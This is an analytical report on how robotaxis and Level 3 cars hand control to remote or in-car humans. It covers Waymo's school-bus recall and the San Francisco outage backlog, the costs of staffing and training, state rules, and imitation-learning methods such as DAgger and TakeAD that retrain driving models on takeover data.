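Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a conflict between waiting for school buses and the software's goal of not holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After an August release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on to clear the path. As at the closed freeway lanes, the software could detect the relevant facts but give them too little weight.

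The filing doesn't mention remote assistance, so these may have been silent failures.

Waymo updated the cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, before the formal recall. But by 1 December, Austin had issued the company's 20th citation of the school year, the school district told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The district had asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when pupils get on and off buses, and said the company refused. The recall filing attributes 12 citations to the fault, so at least eight of the 20 in Austin must have had another cause.

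The 12 January case came after the update, as did another in Austin two days later. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reports a further one on 25 March. On 12 January the car stayed stopped, as the update was meant to ensure, until a remote human answered its question wrongly and it drove on, an error that a fix to the car's priorities can't correct.

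On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it is reviewing happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, which is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time.

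### The San Francisco power outage

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power outage hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also reports that so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and that the delays contributed to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

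*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Some of them were blocking other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if each remote assistant handles one car in isolation.

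Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, had the cars pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves. In its account, Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage and doesn't say how many requests there were, how long the waits lasted, or how many cars stalled. The 7,000 crossings show that many cars coped, but not how long they had to wait first.

The software already had a suitable rule for dark traffic signals. The trouble came from requests for remote help, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its fleet was much smaller. On an ordinary day, a request delays one car by a few seconds, but hundreds of cars making requests at the same time can block a street.

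### How the backlog grows

The average number of busy assistants is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the time each one takes, in hours. For example, if 70 assistants receive 3,000 requests an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, the work adds up to 90,000 seconds each hour, which keeps 25 assistants busy on average. The figure of 70 assistants comes from Waymo, while the request rate and duration are illustrative.

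If the cars send their requests independently, the number of busy assistants averages about 25, with a standard deviation of about 5 (the square root of 25). Forty assistants would nearly always be enough, so a staff of 70 seems more than sufficient.

Now suppose an outage raises the number of requests to 10,000 an hour, and each takes 60 seconds because the scenes are confusing. Keeping up would require 167 assistants. The 70 on duty can answer 4,200 requests an hour, so the backlog grows by 5,800 an hour. After ten minutes, nearly 1,000 requests are waiting, and a new one waits about 14 minutes for an assistant.

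The backlog can't keep growing at that rate, because a car waiting for an answer doesn't reach the next dark signal and send another request. Suppose all 10,000 requests come from 1,200 cars, about as many as Waymo had in the San Francisco Bay Area by October 2026, according to Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026). Each car then sends a request after an average of 7.2 minutes of driving. The queue levels off at about 700 stopped cars, each waiting about ten minutes per request, while the other 500 drive. It comes close to that size within 15 minutes.

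At that point the queue is stable only because more than half the fleet is stopped. Stopped cars also slow the traffic around them, which makes the scenes harder for the remote operators to interpret and delays their answers.

Such an outage would barely change average demand. If it lasted six hours and happened once a year, it would add at most 42,000 requests to an annual total of about 26 million, or 0.16%, so a manager who planned staffing from the yearly average would barely notice it. Hiring for ordinary peaks wouldn't help much either, because those peaks come from many unrelated events that partly cancel out, while an outage can cause every car in the area to request help at the same time. Floods, large evacuations and faulty software updates could do the same.

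### Preventing wrong answers

A better question might have prevented the error in Austin. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. The request could include separate questions about whether red lights are flashing and whether a stop arm is out, with "can't tell" as an answer that keeps the car stopped. It could also include a few seconds of video, since a single image may capture a flashing light between flashes.

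Motional and May Mobility have assistants approve a plan the car proposes, so the consequence of their answer is clearer. But someone who approves hundreds of sound plans may stop examining them closely. Many drivers in Victor's test-track study trusted the automation too much after only half an hour. None of the letters includes a test of how the wording of questions affects accuracy.

The car could also treat the answer as evidence instead of an instruction. Suppose its software puts the chance that the signals are active at 90%, and assistants give the wrong answer in 2% of cases. The chance that the signals are active after a "No" is then

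(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%.

That is far too high to drive past a bus full of children when waiting takes a minute or two. If a second assistant independently answers "No" too, the chance falls to about 0.4%. But the two would see the same images and read the same question, so their mistakes would probably be linked. If the second repeats the first one's mistake half the time, the chance falls only to about 8%.

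The calculation also needs a reliable figure from the car's software, but such figures are least reliable in unfamiliar scenes. A simpler rule would require a second assistant to check any answer that would send a stopped car forward near pupils or road workers. If 5% of the 3,000 hourly requests in the example needed this check, it would occupy only one or two more assistants. None of the letters describes such a rule.

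### Preventing backlogs

Waymo's main response to the outage was to have its cars request help less often. It began giving the whole fleet information about regional power outages so that the cars could cross dark traffic signals more decisively. In the example, if cars resolved nine in ten of the extra 7,000 requests without help, 3,700 requests an hour would remain. Even if each took a minute, they would occupy only 62 of the 70 assistants.

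However, the rule for a four-way stop is not enough at some dark intersections. During the outage, police directed traffic by hand at some of them, and in May 2026 a Waymo robotaxi crashed at an intersection where an officer was doing the same. Cars can safely ask for help less often only if their software can tell when someone is directing traffic at a dark signal.

Remote assistants could also save work by answering once for many cars. An assistant who confirms that the lights are out along a whole street could release every car waiting there, starting with those blocking the others. This would address the problem Stanford CIS identified. But any mistake would affect all those cars, so a shared answer would deserve a second check.

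Reserve staff could deal with problems that nobody foresaw, but the example would require 97 assistants in addition to the 70 on duty, and they would have to start within minutes. If they took half an hour to log in, the cars would have blocked the streets by then. They would also be idle nearly all year, which would add to the cost of each mile driven.

A company can also reduce the number of cars. Zoox says in its letter that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, brings in more staff, moves requests to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Taking cars out of service early would stop the queue from growing, but a car already stuck in a junction would still need help to leave. In the San Francisco outage, Waymo paused its service only after the backlog had begun causing delays.

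### Rules on remote staff

According to Markey's office, the United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, and nobody has established how much delay would make it unsafe. Some narrower requirements apply. Zoox says its training complies with a California DMV rule, and a federal exemption for its unusual vehicles sets conditions on training and reporting. According to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), the US Department of Transportation published a strategy in September 2026 in which it expects a rulemaking on the performance of driving systems, but the strategy creates no new obligations.

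States have acted first on cars that get in the way of emergency crews. Texas now requires companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). California went further with SB 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. Most of the law takes effect in July 2028.

The California law addresses some of the problems in the outage. During a systemwide failure, companies will have to tell local authorities the location and condition of their cars. They will also have to keep technicians nearby who can deal with a blocked street, and may face fines if a car obstructs emergency services for more than 30 minutes. The state's DMV still has to decide how quickly companies must respond.

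The law also requires remote drivers to work in the United States and hold an American licence. Infobae notes that the law distinguishes these drivers from remote assistants. The requirement therefore covers operators like Tesla's, who already meet it, but not Waymo's assistants in the Philippines. It would not have changed what happened in Austin, where the assistant was already in Michigan and the car was still driving itself.

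## What each approach costs

Training software to handle lane closures costs a company about the same whether the software runs in a hundred cars or a hundred thousand. Test drives, labelling, simulation, computing and validation are mostly fixed costs, so the cost per mile falls as the fleet drives more. Handover is mostly a running cost. The company pays remote staff for every hour on duty and pays someone to fetch stuck cars, while passengers and drivers lose time. These costs grow with the fleet unless the cars need help less often per mile.

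The division between upfront and ongoing costs is approximate. Remote assistance needs software, offices and trained staff before the first request arrives, and developers have to keep collecting data because roads keep changing.

### The price of remote assistance

Waymo's staffing figures for February 2026 allow a rough estimate of what remote assistance costs. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week. The cars drove about 4 million miles a week, so each hour of assistance covered about 340 miles. If an hour costs $30, remote assistance costs about 9 cents a mile, or $18 million a year. Waymo was providing about 400,000 rides a week, so that is about 88 cents a ride.

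The $30 an hour is an assumption. It may be too high for the half of the assistants who work in the Philippines, but it also has to cover supervisors, training, offices and data connections. At $15 an hour the cost would be about 4 cents a mile, and at $60 about 18 cents.

The table applies the same $30 to other staffing levels for the same 3,000 cars.

| Staffing | People on duty | Cost per mile | Cost per year |
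|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many requests | 35 | 4 cents | $9 million |
| Waymo in February 2026 | 70 | 9 cents | $18 million |
| Waymo plus a reserve for outages | 167 | 21 cents | $44 million |
| One person for every three cars | 1,000 | $1.26 | $262 million |
| One person for every car | 3,000 | $3.78 | $786 million |

Halving the number of requests would save about $9 million a year. The real saving would probably be smaller, because a small team needs more spare capacity relative to its average workload than a large one.

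Waymo had about 43 cars for each assistant on duty. Trial guidelines that China's Ministry of Transport published in December 2023 are much stricter, requiring at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis. Chinese wages are lower than the $30 in the table, but in any country with such a rule, a company already at the minimum saves nothing on staff when better software makes its cars request help less often.

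The reserve row uses the earlier example of a power outage, in which a fleet needed 97 assistants in addition to the 70 on duty. Keeping those 97 on duty all year would cost about $25 million, more than the regular staff costs. The company would have little financial reason to pay for this. *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*, by the investment research firm Sacra, estimates Waymo's revenue at $355 million a year as of February 2026, or about $13.50 per car per hour. If all 1,200 cars in the example stood still for six hours, the company would lose less than $100,000 in fares. Most of the harm would fall on other people stuck in the traffic, including ambulance crews, and would not appear in the company's accounts unless a regulator fined the company.

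Sending someone to a car costs far more than helping it remotely. Tow-truck drivers could earn more than $20 for closing a door that a passenger had left open, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*, which draws on Washington Post reporting. A 30-second remote response costs 25 cents at the assumed rate, so closing one door costs as much as 80 responses. Waymo offered $60 to $80 for a tow, but its cars need a flatbed lorry, which normally costs much more. One operator said that finding the car could take up to an hour.

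### Staff savings against Waymo's losses

Alphabet reports Waymo's results only as part of a division called Other Bets, which lost $7.51 billion in 2025, according to Parameter. Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) reports that the division lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier, on revenue of $372 million. Some of those losses come from other businesses, but the estimated $18 million for a full year of remote assistance is less than 1% of the division's loss in that quarter.

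Waymo's funding is on a similar scale. It raised $16 billion in February, according to its *Accelerating our global growth* (2026), and borrowed $5 billion in October, according to Jayaprakash's *Alphabet's Waymo secures $5 billion term loan to accelerate expansion*. Before the loan closed, WDEZ carried a report that its interest rate could be more than five percentage points above the benchmark. That margin alone would cost over $250 million a year, about 14 times the estimated cost of the remote staff.

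Waymo therefore has little to gain at present from replacing remote assistants with better training data, if staff costs are the only saving. If a $100 million data programme halved the number of requests, it would save about 4.4 cents a mile and pay for itself after 2.3 billion miles, or 11 years at the February pace. Waymo would need another reason to spend that much, such as fewer crashes or a service that can operate on more roads.

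The calculation changes as fleets grow and other costs fall. The same programme would pay for itself in about a year if the fleet drove ten times as many miles. Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week and aims for a million by the end of 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown*. If miles and staff grew in proportion to rides, a million rides a week would require about 175 assistants on duty and cost $46 million a year for that staffing.

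McKinsey's *What is a self-driving car?* estimates that a robotaxi service with 1,000 cars in a typical American city cost $8.20 per vehicle mile in total in 2024, and that this could fall to about $1.30 by 2035. Nine cents a mile is about 1% of the 2024 cost and 7% of the 2035 cost. Requiring one person for every three cars would add $1.26 a mile at the assumed wage, nearly as much as the total projected cost for 2035.

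### The fixed costs of coverage

Industry experts surveyed for McKinsey's *Where to next?* estimate that software for an urban robotaxi needs more than $3 billion of investment before it is ready for the market. McKinsey suggests that cost estimates for high levels of automation have risen partly because of the work needed to handle rare situations and validate the system. An earlier survey, described in McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward*, put the estimate at more than $5 billion. *Where to next?* reports that estimates for robotaxis rose slightly, so its figure may be lower because it covers only software.

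Actual spending has been much higher. Sacra's *Booking.com of robotaxi* reports that Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, spent over $10 billion and that Waymo has raised over $27 billion. Those totals also include money for cars, depots and operations, so they overstate the cost of coverage. Sacra argues that newer companies can build a driving system with a third to a fifth of the capital, because entering a city no longer requires custom engineering for every edge case. If so, learned models that generalise have already made coverage cheaper, though the newer companies have not yet run driverless fleets the size of Waymo's.

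Computing is a large part of the fixed cost. According to McKinsey's *Reinventing autonomous driving in the age of generative AI*, some leading developers are building up training capacity close to that of 90,000 H100s, which are NVIDIA chips for training AI models. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, running that many all year would cost about $1.6 billion. Spread over the 208 million miles a year that Waymo was driving in February, that would add about $7.60 per mile. A carmaker whose customers drove a billion miles a month with the software would pay about 13 cents per mile for the same computing. A company with millions of cars can therefore afford to pursue coverage much further than one with a few thousand.

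The cost of more training data depends on whether a company pays test drivers to collect it or records it during passenger trips. Naumann and colleagues estimated that their model would need about 273,000 more hours of driving to reduce its path error by another 5%. Those hours would cost about $14 million with a paid driver in a test car, assuming $50 an hour. To save that much in staff costs in one year, Waymo would need the 5% improvement to eliminate about three-quarters of all requests for help, which is hardly plausible. But a fleet in service records its drives while passengers pay for them, so its extra cost is mainly for storing and selecting the recordings.

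Labelling rare situations can be relatively cheap. At the 82% acceptance rate that Huang and colleagues reported, their experts would have reviewed about 24,400 clips to obtain 20,000 rare situations. Even if each review had taken an hour at $30, the work would have cost about $730,000. The expensive parts are recording enough driving to contain those clips, training a large model on them, and checking that the new model is safe.

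Checking safety only by driving on real roads would cost the most. A fleet has to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers. At $8.20 a mile, that would cost about $2.3 billion. Fares would recover some of the money, but no developer could afford to repeat the test for every software update. Developers use simulation instead, which adds to their computing costs. McKinsey describes the volume of simulation needed for end-to-end models as immense.

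End-to-end learning may still reduce the total. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of the experts expected it to cut development costs by 10% to 20%, and another 35% expected larger cuts. The experts also named safety and regulatory concerns as its biggest challenge, so some of the savings on programming could go to validation.

### The price of a handover in the car

In a Level 3 car, the human who takes over is the customer, who pays for the system and receives no wage. S&P Global puts the price of the first Level 3 systems in Europe at €6,000 to €7,000. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that American buyers of Mercedes' Drive Pilot had to pay for the hardware and then $2,500 a year to use it. An owner who spent half an hour in suitable traffic on 230 days a year would get 115 hours of free time for about $22 an hour, not counting the hardware. Every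 takeover request interrupts that time, so frequent handovers make the system less valuable to the customer.

Remote assistance costs about $6,100 per robotaxi per year in the February estimate. That is more than twice the Mercedes subscription, but a robotaxi works all day and needs no one in the driver's seat.

Developing a Level 3 system for motorways costs up to $1.5 billion, roughly double the cost of a Level 2 system that also works on city streets. These figures come from the survey behind McKinsey's *Where to next?*, as reported by Reuters in *Carmakers Push Toward ‘Eyes-Off’ Driving, Raising Questions of Safety, Liability* (Claims Journal, 2026). The estimate is rough, since McKinsey's previous survey put Level 3 motorway driving at more than $2 billion. At $2,500 a year, a carmaker would need 600,000 annual subscriptions to recover $1.5 billion, even if the service cost nothing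 to run.

Level 3 is expensive because carmakers must still do most of the work of preparing the car for rare situations, even though it can hand control to a driver. A carmaker that can keep a car safe at motorway speed until the driver takes over has already solved much of the harder problem of building a Level 4 system, which doesn't need a driver to take over. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Reuters that it makes more sense to build a Level 4 system for a useful range of conditions.

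Costs may fall, though the legal risk would remain. Doug Field, a senior Ford executive, says the company can offer eyes-off driving "in a very affordable way", and Ford plans to put it in affordable electric models from 2028. S&P Global expects cheaper sensors and better development tools to make later Level 3 systems more viable than the first ones, which BMW and Mercedes withdrew partly because of cost.

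### The costs of failure

A software recall may cost little per car, but losing service can cost much more. Sacra's revenue estimate comes to about $17 a ride, based on Waymo's February figures. If a suspension such as the current freeway ban reduced 500,000 weekly rides by a hypothetical 10%, the company would lose about $850,000 a week in fares, or $44 million a year. That is nearly five times what it could save by halving requests for remote assistance. Fewer rides would also reduce some running costs, but even a 3% drop would cost more in fares than halving requests would save.

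This favours spending on coverage, provided the spending prevents the failures. Waymo paid to develop and release a fix for closed freeway lanes, but its cars entered more of them that autumn. The cars might have avoided some of those closures for less money by stopping to request help, if their software had detected the problem. But stopping on a freeway also risks a crash, so the cheaper option is not always available.

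A single serious crash can cost more than years of staffing. Claims Journal reports that a judge upheld a $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. That sum would pay for Waymo's remote assistants for 13 years at the estimated rate, or for about 97,000 annual subscriptions to Drive Pilot. One verdict is a poor guide to the average cost of a crash, but a company needs enough money or insurance to survive a rare large verdict.

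In-car handover also raises the question of who pays for a crash. S&P Global states that the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above, but American law is less settled. Responsibility for a Level 3 crash is murky, according to a law journal article cited by Claims Journal. A takeover makes it even harder to assign. If a driver grabs the wheel three seconds after a takeover request and swerves into another car, she may blame the late request, while the carmaker may blame her steering.

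Liability also affects when a car hands over to its driver. A carmaker that pays for crashes but not for interruptions has a reason to set the uncertainty threshold low, so that the car hands over early and often. False alarms then interrupt the driver, who may cancel her subscription. S&P Global lists regular deactivation among the reasons early Level 3 systems disappointed customers.

A carmaker still faces legal risk when the driver stays in charge at all times. The jury held Tesla partly responsible for the crash even though Autopilot is a Level 2 system.

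## Using handovers to choose new training data

Each handover costs money or takes someone's attention, but it can produce a useful training example. At the lane closure, the log records the scene that raised the car's uncertainty and the path a person then chose. Engineers can train the next software version on these recordings so that it can pass similar closures without help.

In theory, using handovers to choose training data should work better than adding ordinary driving. If handovers help engineers make lane closures ten times as common in the training data, a network would need only a hundredth as much data to learn them, assuming the result from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's artificial problem applies.

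### The procedure

1. Train a driving model on recorded human driving and set an uncertainty threshold.
2. Let the car drive until its uncertainty crosses the threshold or a human takes over.
3. Record what the sensors detected before and during the handover, and what the human did.
4. Discard recordings in which the human's action was wrong or unnecessary.
5. Add the rest to all the earlier data and retrain the model.
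6. Set the threshold again, test the new version, release it and return to step 2.

Retraining changes the model's uncertainty scores, so engineers have to set the threshold again. If they use conformal calibration, they need recorded failures of the new version, and a better version produces fewer. With 19 failures instead of 99, the lowest miss rate they can usefully guarantee rises from 1% to 5%.

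The most useful recordings come from scenes with high epistemic uncertainty. Hoel and colleagues suggest using this uncertainty to focus training on situations where the agent needs it.

### DAgger

The procedure builds on the DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) algorithm. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced it to fix a weakness of behaviour cloning. Suppose a model makes the wrong choice in one of every 10,000 decisions in positions that human drivers normally reach. Over 1,000 decisions, it has about a 10% chance of making a mistake. But one mistake can put the car in a position missing from the training data, where the model may get every later decision wrong. The expected number of mistakes can therefore grow with the square of the number of decisions. In this example, the upper limit is 100.

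In DAgger, the model drives while an expert gives the right action for every position it reaches. Engineers add these answers to the earlier data, retrain the model and repeat the process, so the model learns to recover from its own mistakes. Ross and colleagues proved that the model's expected total error then grows only in proportion to the number of decisions. Their proof assumes the expert could recover quickly from any single mistake, which isn't possible if the mistake causes a crash.

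One test of DAgger used a kart-racing game, with a human expert providing the steering. Training on more of the expert's own laps did not improve the driving, because most of the laps were very similar. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds of about 1,000 examples each, and never did after 15 rounds.

On a real road, DAgger would let a half-trained model drive while a person labelled every moment by turning a steering wheel that had little or no effect on the car. People steer badly without feedback, and constant labelling exhausts them.

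### Asking only at difficult moments

*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduces SafeDAgger, a version of DAgger that needs less labelling. A second network predicts whether the model's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. If so, the expert takes over, and only those moments are added to the training data.

In a racing simulator, a model trained this way drove the test tracks perfectly after three rounds. Standard DAgger, given the same number of randomly chosen examples, improved more slowly. The expert was a program that received the car's exact position and its distance to other cars from the simulator, while the model had only a camera image. In traffic, the expert did 11% of the driving at first and less over the later rounds.

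*EnsembleDAgger* (2018) added a test of uncertainty. The model may act only if its action is close to the expert's and the networks in an ensemble largely agree. Checking the first condition requires the expert's action at every moment, which a program can supply but a person who isn't driving can't. *TubeDAgger* (2025) lists several later variants that also aim to consult the expert less often.

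In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), a human driver decided when the car seemed unsafe, took control, and kept it until the car had recovered. The new training data consisted only of these recoveries. The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road, both in a simulator and in a real car with simulated obstacles. In the simulator, the model learned faster and more steadily than with DAgger. By the last of five rounds, it needed so little correction that the researchers collected fewer examples than in earlier rounds.

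Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to set an uncertainty threshold. They recorded the ensemble's uncertainty each time the human stepped in and set the threshold to the average of the last quarter of these values. This ties the threshold to human judgement, but because it is an average, it would miss many of the takeovers used to set it, and about half of them if the values are spread symmetrically. The method also ignores uncertainty during uneventful driving, so it does not account for false alarms. The researchers used the threshold only to analyse the trained model and left its use in triggering handovers to later work.

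### Learning during the drive

AdaRIP, the adaptive version of robust imitative planning, was an early test in driving of handovers triggered by ensemble variance. Filos and colleagues used a validation dataset to set the variance threshold to match a chosen rate of missed failures. After requesting a handover, the car follows the expert's path, stores the scene with that path, and updates its networks during the drive.

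The researchers tested AdaRIP on the new road layouts that the original system handled worst. The success rate rose with more expert demonstrations, but they show this only in a chart, without stating the size of the gain. The expert was again a program, CARLA's built-in autopilot. The demonstrations came from the same kinds of scene as the tests, so the result shows that the system can learn roundabouts from demonstrations at roundabouts, but not that this training helps anywhere else.

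Filos and colleagues acknowledge that AdaRIP needs many demonstrations and is prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. If every car in a fleet updated itself, the operator would also have to check a different software version for each car. Retraining centrally on both old and new data reduces forgetting and leaves only one version to test.

### TakeAD

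In December 2025, Liu, Gao and colleagues (a different team from the one behind OpenLongTail) published a fuller test in *TakeAD*. They had no public data on real takeovers, so they simulated them in CARLA. Their model drove routes containing the types of scenario it handled worst, while an expert program ran alongside it. The program took over for two seconds if it predicted a collision or if its steering differed from the model's by more than a set amount. The simulator gave the program the exact position and motion of all road users. The researchers discarded the few takeovers in which the program itself crashed, left the route or got stuck.

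In each round of training, the model first learned to imitate the expert, using the takeovers together with the original demonstrations, as in DAgger. Liu and colleagues then used a form of direct preference optimisation, a method from language-model training, to make the expert's action more probable than the one the model had favoured. They argue that imitation alone makes good actions more likely but does not suppress bad ones.

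The table gives results on 220 simulated test routes separate from the training routes. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for violations. A route counts as a success if the car finishes it on time without a violation. The three middle rows come from a shorter test, which apparently had a single round.

| Training | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before takeover data | 61.82 | 25.35% |
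| Imitation only | 63.64 | 29.82% |
| Preference stage only | 63.44 | 33.18% |
| Both stages | 65.85 | 34.88% |
| Both stages, four rounds | 71.39 | 40.83% |
| Expert program | 96.25 | 83.49% |

Four rounds raised the driving score by 15% and the success rate by 15 percentage points, from about 56 successful routes to about 90. The model's open-loop error rose slightly, from 0.87 to 0.91 metres, so an open-loop test would not have shown the improvement. The driving score also rose from 68 to 77 on a second benchmark of partly hidden hazards, which suggests that some of what the model learned transferred.

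The study lacks a comparison with a model that received the same amount of extra training on ordinary driving. In the OpenLongTail tests, random drives alone produced most of the gain, so some of TakeAD's improvement might not depend on takeovers. Zhang and Cho's comparison with randomly chosen examples is better evidence that choosing difficult moments helps, although their driving task was much simpler.

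TakeAD's gains levelled off after the fourth round. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the underlying model, which detects traffic lights as objects but doesn't explicitly recognise whether they are red or green. More takeovers at traffic lights would do little to fix that, because the model lacks the information that explains why the expert stopped, so developers would have to improve its perception first.

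### How much help to give

Too much help can also harm learning. Abouelazm and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent to cross simulated intersections without traffic lights and limited how much of its training could include expert advice. In the best version, the agent followed the expert for five steps after a request, then had to act alone for five steps before it could ask again. The expert was CARLA's traffic-control program, which has exact data on every vehicle. The agent drove without the expert during the tests, so the results reflect what the agent had learned.

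| Advice budget | Success at 75% traffic density | Success at full density |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 55% |
| 25% of training | 69% | 58% |
| 50% of training | 74% | 61% |
| 75% of training | 64% | 47% |

The gain from the 50% budget is not much larger than the typical variation between runs (about five percentage points), and the researchers trained each version only three times. The 14-point difference between the 50% and 75% budgets in the densest traffic is more convincing. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute the decline to over-reliance on the expert. When they let the agent stop following advice early if it rated its own action as probably better, success with the 75% budget rose to 72% and 59%.

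Cars on public roads should request human help every time they need it, so a company can't cap the number of handovers. The company can, however, limit how much of its training data comes from them.

### Failures that never enter the data

A silent failure triggers no request, so it never becomes a training example this way. In SafeDAgger, if the second network wrongly predicts that the steering is safe, nobody labels that moment.

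Retraining on handovers can therefore make a system look much safer than it is. In the earlier example, a fleet met 100 dangerous new situations in a million miles, 20 of which caused silent failures. Its detector caught 76 and missed 24. Suppose the retrained cars handle all 76 without failing, and the fleet then meets the same 100 situations over another million miles. Justified requests fall from 76 to about four, a drop of 95%. But the cars still miss at least 20 dangers, so undetected failures fall by at most about a sixth.

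Developers need other ways to find these cases. HG-DAgger and TakeAD can catch some of them because their triggers don't depend on the model's uncertainty. A driverless fleet has nobody in the car to take over, but its operator can examine crashes, complaints and police reports, and have people review a random sample of drives with no request for help. A carmaker can also run its software in the background while customers drive, and record where its planned path differs from theirs. Most of those differences will be harmless, so people or software have to pick out the ones that matter.

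### Takeovers that teach the wrong lesson

A takeover doesn't prove the car was about to make a mistake. Test drivers often step in as a precaution, and an owner may take the wheel at the same motorway exit every day out of habit. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that people can't fully observe what an agent is planning and may interrupt it before it can recover. If engineers treat every takeover as a correction, the model may learn to brake or swerve where its original plan was fine. TakeAD's preference stage could make this worse, because that stage trains the model away from its original action.

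The human's driving may also be a poor example even when the takeover was necessary. In the simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to settle after the automation switched off. TakeAD's two-second recordings work because its expert program is ready immediately, but two seconds of driving by a startled human might contain nothing worth imitating.

Remote assistance produces different labels, such as an answer or a suggested path, which can also be wrong. If a remote assistant's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin had gone into the training data unchecked, the software would have learned to misread flashing lights and extended stop arms.

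Checking labels is easier than answering live requests, because the reviewer can take several minutes and watch what happened next. Engineers can also simulate the scene without the takeover to find out whether the car would have hit anything. But the simulation won't show whether the car should have entered an empty closed lane.

### Fewer requests and less practice

As the cars improve, each new example takes more driving to find. If they need help once every 1,000 miles, a fleet collects 1,000 examples in a million miles. If they need it once every 100,000 miles, collecting the same number takes 100 million miles, or about 25 weeks for a fleet driving 4 million miles a week. A fleet driving a tenth as much would need almost five years.

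TakeAD's supply of new samples shrank less. Its first round produced 8,596 samples and each of the next four produced about 6,000. These figures show the advantage of a simulator, where researchers can keep sending the model into the kinds of scene it handles worst, while a fleet has to wait to encounter them. The figures are not takeover rates, though, because the distance driven could differ between rounds.

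Drivers also get less practice at taking over. An owner who covers 10,000 miles a year in automated mode would go from ten takeovers a year to one in ten years. In the meta-analysis of takeover studies, practice made people about a second faster, but the repeat takeovers usually came within the same experiment, so the benefit might not last a decade. Remote assistants are less affected because each one helps many cars, and a company can reduce its staff as requests fall.

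### Handover rates in real fleets

In the simulator studies, handovers became rarer as the model learned from them. Public information about real fleets is much harder to interpret. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen but gives no figures. Motional's figures show that stationary obstacles account for a shrinking share of its remote interactions, but not whether the rate per mile has fallen.

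Even a published decline in requests per mile would not show that new training data had caused it. After the San Francisco blackout, for example, Waymo began sending its cars outage information, which is meant to reduce requests without learning from past handovers. A company can also reduce requests by raising the uncertainty threshold. In the example above, the fleet has about 1,000 false alarms and 76 justified requests. Teaching the cars to handle all 76 situations would reduce the total by only about 7%. Raising the threshold enough to remove 900 false alarms would reduce it by more than 80%, but the cars would drive no better and would miss more dangers.

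California has required companies testing self-driving cars to file annual disengagement reports, which state how far the cars drove in automated mode and how often they left it because of a fault or a safety concern. These reports can show whether a company's disengagement rate fell in its own testing. They don't count requests that a remote assistant answers while the car stays in automated mode, and they cover testing rather than commercial service.

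A company's disengagement rate also depends on where it tests. Suppose its cars disengage once every 10,000 miles on easy roads and once every 1,000 miles on hard ones. If the company reduces the share of its testing on hard roads from half to a tenth, its overall rate falls by about 65% with no change to the software. Moving more testing to hard roads raises the rate and can hide improvements in the software. Comparisons between companies have the same problem, and the companies' test drivers may also differ in how readily they intervene.

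A company could separate these effects by running its old and new software on the same recorded scenes, with each version's threshold set to produce the same number of false alarms. Neither version could have been trained on these scenes, which would need to include known silent failures. If the new version needed help less often and also made fewer undetected mistakes, the improvement would not be due to easier roads or a higher threshold. To attribute the improvement to handover data, the company would also need to compare the new version with one trained on the same amount of randomly chosen driving data.
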